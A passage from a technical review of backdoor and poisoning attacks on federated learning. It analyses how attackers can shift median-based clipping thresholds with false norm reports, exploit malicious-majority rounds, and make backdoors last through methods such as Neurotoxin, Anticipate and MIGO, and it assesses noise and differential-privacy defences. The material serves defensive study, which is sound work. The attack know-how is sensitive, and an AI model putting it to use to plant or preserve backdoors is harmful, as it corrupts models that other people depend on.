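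Quantile tracking settles at the same percentiles. Attackers who always answer 0 add nothing to the share of ones, so b = (1 − ρ)F(C). If they always answer 1, b = ρ + (1 − ρ)F(C). The threshold stops moving when b reaches 0.5, and setting each expression equal to 0.5 gives the two formulas already derived for the median.

The median is also the safest quantile to track if attackers might try to either raise or lower the threshold. With a target of 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, attackers who always answer 0 keep b at or below 0.8, so the server raises the threshold by at least 2% every round, or more than sevenfold in 100 rounds. With a target of 0.1, the same attackers could answer 1 and drive the threshold towards zero.

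An attacker planting a backdoor would usually want to raise the threshold, because that allows longer malicious updates. Lowering it slows training on the main task and, in *FLAME*, also reduces the noise, which the server scales to the threshold. But once the threshold is below the norms of most honest updates, lowering it further shortens both honest and malicious updates.

### Why uneven client data matters

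Percentiles don't show how much longer the malicious updates can become. In the example with eight honest clients, two attackers raise the threshold from 0.44 to 0.48, which lets their updates be 9% longer. The higher threshold also helps honest clients, because the server shortens their longest updates less. After clipping, the two malicious updates have a combined length of 0.96, which is 29% of the honest updates' combined 3.34. At the original threshold, the figure would have been 27.5%. Adding a third attacker would help the attack far more than moving the median did.

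Suppose that clients hold very different data, and that five of the eight honest norms are 0.2 and the other three are 1.0. The honest median is 0.2. If two attackers report large norms, the two middle values of the ten become 0.2 and 1.0. If the server averages these, the threshold triples from 0.2 to 0.6. After clipping, the attackers' combined length rises from 25% to 43% of the honest total.

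*FLAME* says the adversary cannot influence its median bound, because more than half of the clients are honest and the median therefore always lies within the range of honest norms. The median does lie within that range, but a malicious minority can still move it there, since the range in the second example includes both 0.2 and 0.6. Li and colleagues claim only that malicious clients cannot control the median, which is easier to defend because a minority cannot set it freely.

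Figures from Andrew and colleagues give a rough idea of how far attackers could move the threshold on real tasks. On handwritten characters, the 10th percentile of norms never fell below 0.28 during training, and the 90th never rose above 0.85. By the formulas, attackers need about 44% of the reports to push the median to either percentile, so a smaller group could have changed the threshold by a factor of about three at most. On text from Shakespeare, the corresponding norms were 0.25 and 3.6, which allows a factor of up to 14. These ranges combine changes over time with differences between clients, so the effect within any one round would probably have been smaller.

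Attackers would have less influence over the median if honest norms were more alike. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) add a term to the clients' training loss meant to align honest updates in both direction and length. They introduced it to make malicious updates easier to detect, but if it narrows the spread of norms, it should also make the median harder to move.

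### Rounds in which attackers are the majority

All these limits assume that attackers are a minority in each round, but random selection can give them a majority even when they are a minority of the whole population. If attackers control 20% of a large population and the server draws ten clients per round, six or more are malicious in about 0.6% of rounds. With only 100 clients in the population, the figure is about 0.4%.

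At a rate of 0.6%, a run of 1,000 rounds would have about six rounds with a malicious majority on average. If the threshold is set from the current round's median norm, attackers could raise it as high as they like in each of those rounds and replace the model in one step, as if there were no clipping.

Because ten is even, there are two middle norms. If the server takes their average, five attackers are enough to move the threshold, because the sixth-shortest norm is then one of theirs. At least five of the ten clients are malicious in about 3.3% of rounds. The server could avoid this problem by using the lower middle norm or by selecting an odd number of clients.

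Larger rounds make accidental majorities rare. With 30 clients and the same 20% share, attackers form a majority in about 0.005% of rounds. With 100 clients, they do so in fewer than one round in a billion. This is another reason results from small simulations may not carry over to phone networks. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by having all 20 clients take part in every round, because random selection might pick more malicious clients than honest ones.

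One such round can do more damage to some thresholds than to others. After 100 rounds of ten clients, a history contains 1,000 norms, and six new malicious ones barely change its median. In the first few rounds, the history is too short to offer this protection. Under quantile tracking, a round made up entirely of attackers can raise the threshold by at most about 10.5%, because b cannot fall below zero.

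Using one round's median as the next round's threshold only delays the damage. After a malicious majority raises the threshold in one round, the attacker needs only one compromised client in the next round to exploit it. If 20% of all clients are malicious and the server selects ten per round, it selects at least one malicious client in 89% of rounds.

### False reports under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual norms from the server, so Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report their norms separately. They consider the loss of privacy marginal and note that cryptographic protocols can approximate the median if the norms must stay hidden too.

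In their system, each client must prove that its hidden update is within the final threshold, but not that it reported its norm truthfully. They argue that the second proof is unnecessary because the median tolerates up to 50% malicious inputs. It does in the sense that a minority cannot push the median outside the honest range, but false reports can still move it to the percentiles in the table.

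Checking the reports would not prevent an attacker from raising the median. An attacker can train an update that really is long, report its norm truthfully, and then clip it to the threshold. Clipping shortens the update to the maximum permitted length without changing its direction. To lower the threshold with a truthful report, an attacker has to send a short update and give up influence over the model that a false report would let them keep.

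Clients also self-report the bits used in quantile tracking. In the algorithm of Andrew and colleagues, each client compares its update's norm with the threshold, clips the update, and sends the clipped update to the server with a bit recording the comparison. The server cannot check whether the original update was longer than the clipped one it received.

Two servers that do not collude can measure norms without relying on clients to report them. Each client splits its model into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server, and the servers compute on the parts jointly. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a private version of *FLAME* run this way takes 14,840 seconds for one round with 32 clients and a network of about 11 million parameters. The paper's own framework, ABBR, first compresses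 the models by random projection and takes about 133 seconds. Most of the computation goes into comparing every pair of models for the filter, so measuring norms alone should take much less time.

ABBR shows how a small change to a median rule can undo its robustness. To weaken malicious updates further, it cuts any update longer than the median to the shortest norm in the round. The experiments found this rule highly effective, especially with one of the four filters tested. But the formula implies a weakness, because a single client can set the shortest norm. If one attacker sends an update of almost zero length, the server shrinks every accepted update longer than the median to almost nothing. Another attacker could then send an update just under the median and keep its full length.

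### Which updates should count?

Many defences filter out suspicious updates before averaging. The server can then compute the median norm over all the updates or only those that pass the filter. *FLAME* uses all the updates so that the threshold still reflects the honest majority if the filter removes honest clients by mistake.

FedDAB, the defence with the aligned training loss, sets its threshold to the median norm of only the updates that pass its filter. The filter checks the updates' directions and the signs of their largest entries, but not their lengths. In FedDAB's standard test, six of 20 clients are malicious. If the filter catches all six, the threshold is the median of the remaining honest norms. Without the filter, the attackers could push the median of all 20 norms to the 71st percentile of the honest ones. But if the filter passes all six attackers and removes six honest clients,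 the attackers make up 43% of the remaining group and can push the median to the 87.5th percentile of the remaining honest norms.

A theorem for FedDAB bounds how far its combined update can be from the honest average. With six attackers among 20 clients, the theorem requires at least eight updates to pass the filter. This condition allows six of those eight to be malicious, in which case the attackers would set the median. The bound includes the square of the threshold, so it would grow with the threshold the attackers chose.

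In *Fedward*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that the median in *FLAME* removes too much information from honest updates when the bound is small. They instead set the threshold by the number of clients in the accepted group. If the group has eight of the ten clients, the threshold is the eighth norm on the list. With norms sorted from shortest to longest, two attackers who report very long norms would move the threshold to the longest honest norm, which is 0.90 in the example with eight honest clients, compared with 0.48 under the median. The rule preserves more of the honest updates but also lets attackers send larger updates without being clipped.

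### Staying under the threshold or moving it

At r = 1.5, the threshold of Lycklama and colleagues stopped a single persistent attacker from planting backdoors on common inputs without slowing the main task. This is good evidence that the threshold works against an attacker who stays within it, but little evidence about one who tries to move it, because a single attacker can barely shift the median. One malicious client among 30 can push it only to the 51.7th percentile of honest norms, and one among 40 only to the 51.3rd.

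An attacker who scales updates to 1.5 times the median also raises the median, even without intending to, because those updates have above-median norms. With eight attackers among 30 clients on the digits task, the median could have risen to the 68th percentile of the honest clients' norms. The backdoor's success rate of more than 50% may therefore reflect a higher threshold as well as the greater number of attackers. The CIFAR-10 backdoor passed 50% with 20 attackers among 40 clients, and at that share the median no longer guarantees a limit on how far attackers can raise the threshold.

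None of the attack strategies in their analysis involves false norm reports. Li and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on ClippedClustering, but its attacker treats the threshold as given. The attacker changes the direction of the malicious updates as much as possible while keeping them in the largest group, then scales them to the threshold.

Another of their experiments put very large norms into the history, although the attack was meant to ruin the model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. Five of 20 clients sent the average honest update multiplied by −100. If those norms were all larger than the honest ones, they would have moved the median to about the 67th percentile of honest norms. When clients held similar CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was still 78.44%, compared with 79.71% without an attack. Without clipping, the same defence's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.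 The threshold therefore remained useful even though a quarter of the recorded norms came from attackers.

With very uneven data, accuracy was 31.24% under this attack, compared with 62.52% without an attack. This could be partly because the median was easier to move, but uneven data also makes it harder to group updates by direction. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The tests of FedDAB include an attack based on projected gradient descent, but the projection radius equals the norm of the whole global model, which is normally far larger than the norm of an update. Without a defence, the attack had the same success rates on Fashion-MNIST as ordinary data poisoning, including 92.38% when 30% of clients were malicious. The projection probably never took effect, so the test is not evidence about attackers who adjust their norms to the threshold.

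A direct test would vary the norms that attackers report while keeping the malicious updates and the number of attackers the same. It would need to be repeated with the data divided more and less evenly among clients because, by the arithmetic, a fifth of the clients may be able to change the threshold by a few percent under one division and triple it under another.

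## What does an attacker gain by spreading the poisoning over many rounds?

A clipping threshold limits how far one client can move the global model in one round, but not the total over many rounds. An attacker can therefore add to the backdoor each time the server selects a compromised client. Between those rounds, training by honest clients tends to undo the attacker's changes. Whether the attacker gains from spreading out the poisoning depends on how quickly this happens.

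### A simple model of accumulation and forgetting

The model here is only an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Let b be the distance that the global model has moved towards the attacker's backdoored model. If attackers make up an average share ρ of each round's clients, they add at most ηρM per round. Honest updates remove a fraction κ of the existing displacement, which gives

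b_{t+1} = (1 − κ) · b_t + ηρM

The displacement stops growing when honest clients remove as much as the attacker adds, at

b = ηρM/κ

With η = 1, ρ = 1/30 and M = 3, the attacker adds 0.1 to the model's displacement each round. If honest clients undo half of the displacement each round (κ = 0.5), it levels off at 0.2. If they undo 5% (κ = 0.05), it levels off at 2.0, ten times as far, but the attacker needs about 45 rounds to get within 10% of that level instead of four.

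If the same attacker takes part only once every ten rounds, repeated poisoning helps only if part of the backdoor survives until the next contribution. With κ = 0.05, the displacement eventually swings between about 0.25 just after each contribution and 0.15 just before the next. With κ = 0.5, almost nothing remains after ten rounds, so the displacement never noticeably exceeds 0.1, however long the attack lasts.

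In the model, all malicious updates point in the same direction, but the best direction for a backdoor can change as the network trains. The model also keeps κ constant, although honest updates shrink as training converges, and they counteract a backdoor on common inputs more strongly once it raises honest clients' loss. The quantity b is a distance, not an attack success rate, so a displacement of 0.2 may be enough for one backdoor and far too little for another.

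### How long a backdoor lasts after one round

In the single-round attacks of Lycklama and colleagues, how quickly the model forgot a backdoor varied with the inputs it targeted. Without a norm limit, one boosted update planted backdoors on both common and rare inputs. Honest training almost completely removed the backdoor on common inputs within a few rounds, but the one on rare inputs lasted at least 200 rounds on the digits. When the attacker used pictures of random noise, the model classified them all as the attacker wanted for many rounds before honest updates overwrote the backdoor.

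A displacement that halves in three rounds has a forgetting rate of roughly 0.21, and one that halves in 200 rounds has a rate of roughly 0.0035. If an attacker adds 0.1 per round, the displacement would level off at about 0.5 in the first case and 29 in the second. These figures only indicate the scale of the difference, because the experiments measured success rates, not displacement.

Under a norm bound, one round of poisoning was not enough to plant either backdoor, and the attacker had to poison repeated rounds to plant even the rare-input one.

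### Using weights that honest clients rarely change

An attacker can try to lower κ by choosing where in the network to store the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) proposed avoiding the weights that honest clients change most. The attacker finds the k% of the global model's weights that changed most in the previous round, then sets their gradients to zero while training on the poisoned data, so the backdoor has to use the other weights.

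The method relies on a few weights accounting for most of the length of a typical honest update, so a small mask can avoid most of the overwriting. It made the backdoor last longer only when k was small, around 1%, because a larger mask makes the backdoor harder to learn.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds it takes for the backdoor's success rate to fall below 50% after the attacker leaves. The server clipped updates in every experiment, using the smallest threshold that did not interfere with honest training. In the main tests on Reddit word prediction, the server drew ten of 8,000 clients per round.

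The backdoors made the word predictor complete phrases about groups of people with insults. After 80 attack rounds, a backdoor with a three-word trigger lasted 78 rounds with ordinary training and 123 with Neurotoxin. The lifespans were 54 and 93 rounds with a two-word trigger, and 32 and 122 with a one-word trigger. That one word was common in honest clients' posts, so ordinary training stored the backdoor in weights that those clients often changed.

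In a larger test with 100 clients per round and 150 attack rounds, the backdoor's lifespan rose from 56 rounds to 154. Zhang and colleagues point out that only 150 of the 300,000 updates in the whole training run, or one in 2,000, were malicious. But during the attack, the attacker seems to have sent one of the 100 updates in each round, because Zhang and colleagues treat the number of attack rounds as the time needed to plant the backdoor.

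Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last longer but does not increase how much an attacker can add per round. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 malicious clients out of 200 and a server that clipped updates at norm 3. Neurotoxin's success rate was 10.09% with clipping, compared with 95.15% without a defence. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Neurotoxin, acknowledge that it may not work where ordinary training can't plant the backdoor at all.

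The attack in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reached 99.75% under the same clipping. It optimises a trigger to change the network's output for a picture as much as possible. In a separate test against *FLAME*, the attackers left after 400 rounds and the backdoor kept working for over 1,000 more, while Neurotoxin's gradually faded. Some of that durability may come from the trigger, since Qin and colleagues' optimised trigger worked on half of all pictures even without poisoned updates.

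### Simulating the rounds ahead

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes Anticipate, an attack that tries to find an update that will still work after honest clients have trained the model further. The attacker starts with a candidate update and averages it with simulated honest updates. The attacker then simulates several more rounds with only honest clients, using their own clean data in place of the other clients' data. After every simulated round, the attacker measures the backdoor loss and the main-task loss. They add up the losses from all the rounds and calculate how to change the original update to reduce the total. The attacker repeats this to improve the update, then scales it to the norm limit.

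On CIFAR-10, Wen and colleagues simulated nine rounds with a small pixel pattern as the trigger. Simulating 11 rounds planted the backdoor faster, but the backdoor did not last as long. For the simulation, 100 pictures were enough to produce a strong attack, although each honest client had 500.

The experiments compared Anticipate with a baseline that trains only for the current round. The attacker took part in consecutive rounds in one setting, and in randomly chosen rounds among the first 500 of 2,000 in the other. The table shows the average success rate after the last malicious update, over five runs.

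| Task | Consecutive rounds: baseline | Consecutive rounds: Anticipate | Random rounds: baseline | Random rounds: Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 63.70% | 68.04% | 47.55% | 73.75% |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 70.99% | 77.82% | 59.41% | 80.61% |
| Reddit word prediction | 11.25% | 27.82% | 10.97% | 31.26% |
| Tweet sentiment | 27.93% | 36.92% | 26.88% | 29.93% |

On three of the four tasks, Anticipate had a larger advantage when the attack rounds were random than when they were consecutive, as one would expect if it reduces forgetting between contributions. But the paper gives conflicting figures for the number of consecutive attack rounds, so this comparison is only approximate.

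In the random-round CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker sent 100 of the run's 20,000 updates, or 0.5%. All 100 came in the first 500 rounds, where they made up 2% of the updates. If a server picked ten clients at random each round, an attacker would need to control about 2% of all clients to be included this often. Anticipate therefore needed far fewer malicious updates than an attack in every round, but it would require a larger share of malicious clients than 0.5%.

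Wen and colleagues found that the attack worked with fewer than 20 clients per round but needed more rounds when there were more clients. This fits the per-round limit, since the server divides each update by the number of clients. They also tested Neurotoxin in random rounds. It made the baseline more durable but planted the backdoor slowly and did worse than Anticipate overall. An attacker who missed the previous round would not normally have that round's update, so the researchers estimated Neurotoxin's mask from the attacker's own clean data.

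These results are consistent with Anticipate's failure against common inputs under a tight bound, because Wen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests used an artificial trigger that no honest client had in its data.

### One malicious client in a thousand

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) tested an attacker who took part much less often. Its method, MIGO, adds the backdoor through many small updates late in training, when honest updates no longer change the model much. The attacker trains inside a norm ball of radius 3.0 around the global model, then projects the finished model onto a smaller ball before sending it. When the defense is clipping, the smaller ball's radius equals the clipping threshold, so the attacker can search the larger ball for a good backdoor without sending an update that exceeds the threshold.

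In the most demanding test, one of 1,000 clients was malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round for 1,000 rounds. The attacker took part about 15 times. The backdoor's success rate jumped after each contribution and declined slightly while only honest clients trained. By the end of the attack, three CIFAR-10 backdoors worked on 79% to 97% of their targets. Two made the model label dogs and Southwest planes, respectively, as trucks. The third made it label dogs as cats, in a test where the honest clients' data contained no dogs. The decline between contributions was steepest for the backdoor that labelled dogs as trucks, because the honest clients' data included correctly labelled dogs.

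The server in this test used no defence, so the result does not show whether 15 contributions would be enough under a tight clipping threshold. The attacker was also somewhat lucky to take part 15 times. A single client among 1,000 would take part ten times on average, and 15 or more times in only about 8% of such runs.

With 1% of clients malicious and 300 attack rounds, the same three backdoors reached peak success rates of 92.8%, 99.0% and 96.3%. Six hundred rounds after the attack, they still worked on 33.3%, 90.8% and 87.7% of their targets. A Reddit backdoor peaked at 100% but disappeared within 100 rounds of the attack, so the slow forgetting seen on images doesn't occur on every task.

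Neves also compared MIGO with other methods under clipping, with a threshold of 0.4. For 300 rounds, three of the ten clients in each round were malicious. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 at their peak and at 100 and 600 rounds after the attack.

| Method | Dogs as trucks: peak | After 100 rounds | After 600 rounds | Southwest planes as trucks: peak | After 100 rounds | After 600 rounds |
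|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 41.5% | 30.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 81.6% | 45.1% |
| Neurotoxin | 97.6% | 92.8% | 12.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 75.5% |
| MIGO | 97.2% | 92.3% | 47.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.3% |

All four methods reached a high peak, as expected when 30% of each round is malicious. Every method's backdoor lasted longer on the Southwest planes than on the dogs, so the choice of target affects how quickly a backdoor is forgotten. The choice of method mattered just as much on the dogs, where the two older attacks had mostly failed after 100 rounds while Neurotoxin and MIGO remained above 90%.

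### Pushing in the same direction every round

Small contributions also add up to more if they all point the same way. In the illustrative model with no forgetting, 100 steps of length 0.1 in one direction cover a distance of 10. If each step has an independent random direction, the typical distance is only 1, because most of the movement cancels.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduces PoisonedFL, an attack built around this difference. PoisonedFL is untargeted, meaning it tries to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses whether to increase or decrease each parameter, and all malicious updates then follow that choice. An earlier attack, MPAF, reversed the direction of change for more than 35% of parameters from one round to the next. If all the changes had equal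 size, reversing 35% would leave a cosine similarity of only 0.3 between successive updates.

The attacker also adjusts the size of the updates without knowing the server's defence. Every round, they check how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the number is no higher than expected by chance, the defence has probably been removing the malicious updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The attacker also copies the relative sizes of honest changes, estimated from how the global model moved in the previous round.

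In the experiments, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 genuine ones, and the server selected a tenth of the clients in each round. Under a norm limit, the attack that kept a consistent direction across rounds raised the error rate on MNIST digits from 2.33% to 90.26%, while MPAF raised it to 31.02%. On CIFAR-10, the consistent attack raised the error rate from 34.99% to 90.02%, but MPAF did equally well, so a consistent direction was not always necessary.

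These experiments are only indirect evidence about backdoors. A sixth of all clients were malicious, and a server would detect a model that gets nine digits out of ten wrong. A backdoor attacker's updates are also already somewhat consistent across rounds, because the target stays the same. The experiments do show that a norm limit applied to each round separately can allow very large total damage.

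### How often would the server select an attacker?

If a share p of a large population is malicious and the server draws n clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives this chance for attackers who control 0.1% or 1% of all clients.

| Malicious share of clients | Clients per round | Rounds with at least one attacker | Malicious updates in 1,000 rounds, on average |
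|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 100 |
| 1% | 30 | 26.0% | 300 |
| 1% | 100 | 63.4% | 1,000 |

A round that samples more clients includes more of the attacker's clients on average, but gives each update less weight. These effects cancel, so the average displacement added per round is ηpM for any round size n. With η = 1 and M = 3, this is 0.003 for an attacker with 0.1% of clients and 0.03 for one with 1%.

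To hold the model at an average displacement of 2.0, the attacker with 0.1% of clients would need a forgetting rate of 0.0015 or less, which means at least half the backdoor must remain after about 460 rounds. The attacker with 1% would need at least half to remain after about 46 rounds. Neither could sustain a backdoor that fades within a few rounds. The rare-digit backdoor, which lasted at least 200 rounds, might be feasible with 1% of clients, but it is unclear whether 0.1% would be enough.

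To appear in 95% of rounds with 30 clients each, an attacker would need to control about 9.5% of the population, which is 95 million devices in a network of a billion phones. This supports the argument of Lycklama and colleagues that constant participation is unrealistic in large deployments. Wen and colleagues agree that attackers are very unlikely to take part in more than a fraction of the rounds.

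However, the test with one client in 1,000 suggests that an attacker doesn't always need to participate constantly. The argument is therefore strong for backdoors that fade quickly but weaker for durable ones. Repeating that test with a tight clipping threshold and a rare target would be more decisive.

The argument also assumes that attackers have to compromise real devices. Xie and colleagues reply that an attacker can register fake ones instead, for example by running phone emulators on a laptop. This is more plausible in smaller deployments. To make up 1% of clients, an attacker would need about ten million fake phones in a network of a billion, but only about 1,000 for an app with 100,000 users.

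Fake devices could also be selected more often than genuine ones. Neves notes that servers usually require phones to meet extra criteria, such as being connected to power. If genuine phones meet the criteria 10% of the time and fake ones always report that they do, fake phones that make up 0.1% of the population would make up about 1% of the eligible devices.

### Federations of a few organisations

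A federation of 20 organisations that all take part in every round doesn't get this protection from random selection. With η = 1 and M = 3, one dishonest member can shift the model by up to 0.15 per round, 50 times the average for an attacker who controls 0.1% of the phones in a network. At κ = 0.05, the displacement would level off at 3.0.

Neves tested a federation of 20 organisations with 1,024 pictures each. Four of them attacked in each of 300 rounds, and the success rates of the backdoors on Southwest planes and on the class missing from honest data both peaked above 90%. The server used no defence, and a group of 20 is unlikely to have four colluding members. Fenaux and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which a lone attacker got past clipping, although the threshold may have been loose.

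## Does added noise stop a backdoor that respects the bound?

A malicious update below the clipping threshold passes through unchanged, and an attacker can send many of them. Random noise disturbs updates of any size, so a server might use it against backdoors that clipping doesn't affect. Sun and colleagues tested weak differential privacy, in which the server clips updates and then adds only the amount of noise that experiments suggest will disrupt backdoors. Private training uses the same two steps with much more noise.

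If the server adds the noise after averaging the updates, no client can avoid it. Each client can instead add noise to its own update before sending it, so that the server never receives the exact update. This suits clients who don't trust the server, but a malicious client can leave the noise out or replace it with something else.

### Noise along one direction

Suppose the server adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of the global model in each round. A simple way to judge the noise is to compare it with a backdoor update along the update's direction. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so its component along the update has standard deviation σ, no matter how many parameters the network has.

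The total length of the noise can greatly overstate its effect on a backdoor. In a network with 44,426 weights, the size of the digit network used by Lycklama and colleagues, noise with σ = 0.025 has a total length of about 5.3. One attacker among 30 clients, with M = 3 and η = 1, moves the model by 0.1. The noise is more than 50 times as long, but its typical size along the backdoor's direction is 0.025, a quarter of the attacker's step.

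Repetition also favours the attacker. Noise from different rounds partly cancels, so after T rounds its standard deviation along the backdoor's direction is σ√T. A backdoor that adds ηρM in the same direction every round has moved the model by ηρMT. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

ηρM√T / σ

In the example, it is 4 after one round and 40 after 100. With σ = 0.5, the noise would be five times as large as the attacker's step in the first round, but the backdoor would be as large as the noise after 25 rounds and twice as large after 100.

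Honest training slows this growth if it undoes a share κ of the backdoor each round, as in the earlier model of forgetting. Suppose it undoes the same share of the accumulated noise. The backdoor then levels off at ηρM/κ, and the variance v of the noise settles where

v = (1 − κ)² · v + σ²

For small κ, this gives a standard deviation of about σ/√(2κ). Dividing the backdoor's displacement by it gives a ratio of about

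ηρM · √(2/κ) / σ

With κ = 0.05 and σ = 0.025, the displacement is 2.0 and the noise is about 0.08, a ratio of about 25. To lower the ratio to 1, the server would need a σ of about 0.63, and the noise added each round would have a total length of about 133.

Halving the clipping threshold M also halves the noise needed for the same ratio. Slower forgetting helps the attacker less than it did without noise, because the old noise also fades more slowly. If κ falls to a quarter of its value, the displacement quadruples but the ratio only doubles.

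### Why distance is not enough

The ratio compares distances and doesn't measure the network's output, which is what an attacker cares about. Even if the model has moved a long way towards the attacker's target, noise in other directions can make the backdoor fail by changing the features it relies on. Some backdoors are probably more sensitive to such changes than others, and the formula doesn't account for this.

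The noise must be small enough that the model can still learn the main task. Honest updates that agree from round to round add up faster than noise, so noise tends to preserve what clients push for consistently and blur what they push for weakly. This works against a backdoor when attackers push for it more weakly than clients push for the main task. But an honest client with unusual data also pushes weakly, since few others hold similar data. Noise that removes a backdoor on rare inputs may therefore remove useful knowledge about other rare inputs.

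An attacker can also repair some of the noise's damage to the backdoor, because each malicious client the server selects receives the current noisy model and trains from there. Noise could also change the forgetting rate, since it raises honest clients' losses and may make their updates larger. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether a noise level is tiny or enormous compared with the attacker's contribution, but not for predicting a success rate.

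### What does a privacy guarantee promise?

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results,

P(result with the first dataset) ≤ e^ε · P(result with the second dataset) + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. At user level, the two datasets differ by all of one client's data rather than by one record.

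Suppose that training without attackers has probability p of producing a model that gives the attacker's label on some input. Adding one malicious client can raise this probability to at most e^ε · p + δ. Each additional client can multiply it by up to e^ε again, so k colluding clients can raise it to at most about e^(kε) · p, plus a term that depends on δ. k counts malicious clients over the whole of training, so a client that attacks in 100 rounds counts once, provided that ε covers all those rounds.

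The table gives the limit for p = 1%, ignoring δ. "None" means the formula gives more than 100%, so it rules nothing out.

| Privacy budget ε | 1 malicious client | 2 clients | 5 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 12.2% | None |
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.4% | None | None |
| 5 | None | None | None | None |

A budget of ε = 0.1 would give real protection against a small group of clients, but the experiments below use budgets between 1 and 113. At ε = 5, the guarantee does not rule out complete success by a single client, though the attack may still fail in practice.

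The guarantee is even weaker when ε applies to single records, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. A malicious client that poisons 300 examples then counts as a group of 300, so an ε of 1 per record becomes an effective ε of 300 for the group.

Researchers can turn the same inequality into a certificate that a prediction will withstand a certain number of attackers. Li and colleagues credit a 2023 paper, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks*, with certified guarantees for differentially private federated learning. A simple certificate follows from group privacy. Suppose that training without attackers produces the right label with probability p_A and the next most likely label with probability p_B. Ignoring δ, k attackers can lower the first to e^(−kε) · p_A and raise the second to e^(kε) · p_B. The right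 label remains the most likely one if

k < ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε)

With p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, this certifies the prediction against 22 malicious clients at ε = 0.1, two at ε = 1 and none at ε = 5.

Such a certificate covers one input at a time. Its probabilities are over the randomness of the whole training process, so estimating them directly would require many training runs. The certificate also depends on the model being confident when there is no attack. Models are often least confident on rare inputs, which are the easiest for attackers to target.

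### Early experiments with clipping and noise

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested train-and-scale on word prediction with user-level private training. The attackers knew the clipping threshold because the server sends it to all clients in this kind of training. The attack needed about 5% of the clients in a round.

In tests of different noise levels with the threshold fixed at 15, the attack still reached 25% backdoor accuracy at a noise level of 0.1. Backdoors for five of the ten target sentences exceeded the threshold, so this result covers only the sentences that needed shorter updates. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute to the length of the backdoored updates. Thresholds low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

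They measured success after a single round of attack, when a simple signal-to-noise comparison most favours the defender. An attacker who returned in later rounds could have added to the backdoor while the noise across rounds partly cancelled out.

Sun and colleagues reported a better result for the defender. On the digit task, with one attacker in every round, a clipping threshold of 5 was too loose to stop the attack by itself. Adding Gaussian noise to each parameter weakened the backdoor further without much harm to the main task. They took reasonable values for the threshold and the noise from earlier work on private training, but gave no rule for choosing them.

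The amount of noise in this experiment is uncertain because the text gives 0.025 as the variance, while the plot's legend gives it as the standard deviation. A variance of 0.025 means a standard deviation of about 0.158. At M = 5, the attacker can move the model by 0.167 per round. If the server added the noise to the averaged update, the first round's signal-to-noise ratio was 6.7 if 0.025 is the standard deviation, or about 1.1 if it is the variance.

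What the experiment shows depends on which noise figure is right. If honest clients undo half of this backdoor within three rounds, which is plausible for a common target such as the digit seven, the long-run ratio of the backdoor to the noise along its direction would be about 20 with the smaller noise and 3 with the larger. A ratio of 20 would mean that noise can disrupt a backdoor far larger than itself in that direction, and that the simple picture misses much of what matters, while the result would be less surprising at a ratio of 3.

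Honest clients could also help correct this target. Clipping with slight noise often failed to stop the backdoor in the experiments of Lian and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues described earlier. Li and colleagues note that weak differential privacy can suppress Wang and colleagues' edge-case backdoors but reduces ordinary accuracy.

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) studied noise added by clients and by the server. Li and colleagues report that the study found differential privacy made models more robust to backdoors while keeping acceptable accuracy. Li and colleagues later tested whether client-added noise is safe to combine with defences that inspect updates, which the 2022 finding does not establish.

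### Can the server calculate how much noise it needs?

FLAME, the defence that clips at the median norm, replaces trial and error with a rule. In each round, the server multiplies the median norm M_t by a factor λ to get the noise level:

σ_t = λ · M_t, with λ = √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The noise therefore shrinks along with honest updates as training converges. The formula comes from the Gaussian mechanism, a standard method in differential privacy that scales the noise to the largest change one contribution can make.

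With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, λ is about 4.8. If the median norm is 0.5, every parameter gets noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is several times the length of an entire honest update. A network of realistic size is unlikely to learn with that much noise. A noise standard deviation of 0.01 with a median norm of 1 corresponds to an ε of about 480. The usual proof of the formula covers only ε below 1, so λ is better treated here as a setting to tune than as the result of a privacy calculation.

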